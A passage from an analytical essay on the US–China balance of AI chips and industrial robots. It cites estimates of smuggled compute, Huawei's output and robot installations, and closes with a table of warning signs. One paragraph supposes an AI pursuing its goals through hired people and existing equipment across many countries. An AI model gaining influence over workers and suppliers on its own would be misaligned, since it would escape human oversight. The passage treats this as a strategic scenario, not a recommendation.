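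The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Without the chips accessed remotely abroad, it is 9 percent, close to Epoch AI's figure. Those chips are the least certain part of the total, and the American government might be able to cut off access to them if it wanted to. The number of smuggled chips is nearly as uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

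China's own production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a total gap of about a hundredfold.

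American export policy could change China's supply of compute faster than Chinese engineering could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100, so these exports would roughly double ChinaTalk's total.

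### What each view makes of the split

If machines stay scarce for decades, the American lead in compute would bring little strategic advantage in that time. China would have years to buy chips, copy models and improve its own, while its larger robot industry kept producing. Neither country would gain a decisive advantage soon, and the most likely result is a long rivalry in which each leads in something the other needs.

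People who expect automated factories have the most reason to worry about who starts with more machines. In a Forethought podcast, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still become industrially dominant. China installs 9.2 times as many robots a year as the United States. If both countries' installations doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of 3.2 years to match China, or 1.6 years if they doubled every six months. Adding Japan, South Korea and Germany to the US total cuts the required lead to about a year and a half with yearly doublings. Robots are only one part of industry, but the calculation shows how much allies' factories would matter.

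Compute could hold China back even on this view. At Binder's central estimate, one H100 can control almost four humanoid robots, so 2.8 million H100-equivalents could run about 10 million. If each robot needed ten times as much computing, the same chips could run only about 1 million, half the number of industrial robots in Chinese factories at the end of 2024. The supply of chips would then limit how many robots China could use. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain.

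Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure probably comes from the fact that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. But the comparison holds only if the extra output reflects better technology. A country that doubled its output by building more copies of today's factories would have twice as many weapons, but they would be no more advanced.

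If an AI could achieve its goals through people and existing equipment, the robot figures would hardly matter and the American lead of about seven to one in compute would count in full. But the United States would need access to workers, laboratories and suppliers in many countries. A government that controls its own internet and factories could shut out a foreign AI, so in this case the United States would have its largest advantage everywhere except in China.

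### Signs to watch

| Sign | Latest value | Threshold | View it would favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the industrial robot stock | 9% in 2025 | Below 12% a year through 2030, although AI does most remote work by then | Long delay |
| Share of humanoids going to factories and warehouses | 18% in the first half of 2026 | Below 25% once makers ship 500,000 a year | Long delay |
| Growth of yearly industrial robot installations | 11% in 2025 | Above 50% for two years in a row | Automated factories |
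| Humanoid output | 16,000 in 2025 | Above 500,000 before 2029 | Automated factories |
| Machinery's share of US output | 1.1% in 2017 | Above 3% | Automated factories |
| A plant making robots or machine tools without production workers | No public example | Three months of normal output | Automated factories |
| Gain in output when AI directs factory workers | No factory trial | Doubled output in a controlled trial | Few machines |
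| Jobs that AI agents give to people | Small errands | Projects with 1,000 workers and no human manager, lasting months | Few machines |

These thresholds are rough. Growth of 50 percent a year in installations is at the bottom of the range that past demand shocks suggest. If new factories took a year to build, that rate would produce the 12 percent figure for the stock over three years. The world's current output of precision gears could support about half a million humanoids, so passing that number would show that suppliers had expanded. IDC doesn't expect makers to reach it until 2030.

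Slow robot growth while AI still cannot do most remote work would not be evidence for a long delay, because all three views predict it. A fast rise in humanoid shipments would also be weak evidence if most of the robots still went to shows and research laboratories.

Some of these figures would arrive too late to be useful warnings. IFR published its 2025 count in late September 2026. If the robot stock doubled every year from January 2030, the first full-year figures would appear in September 2031, after the stock had more than tripled. Orders for gears and machine tools, and satellite images of new plants, would show the change a year or more earlier.
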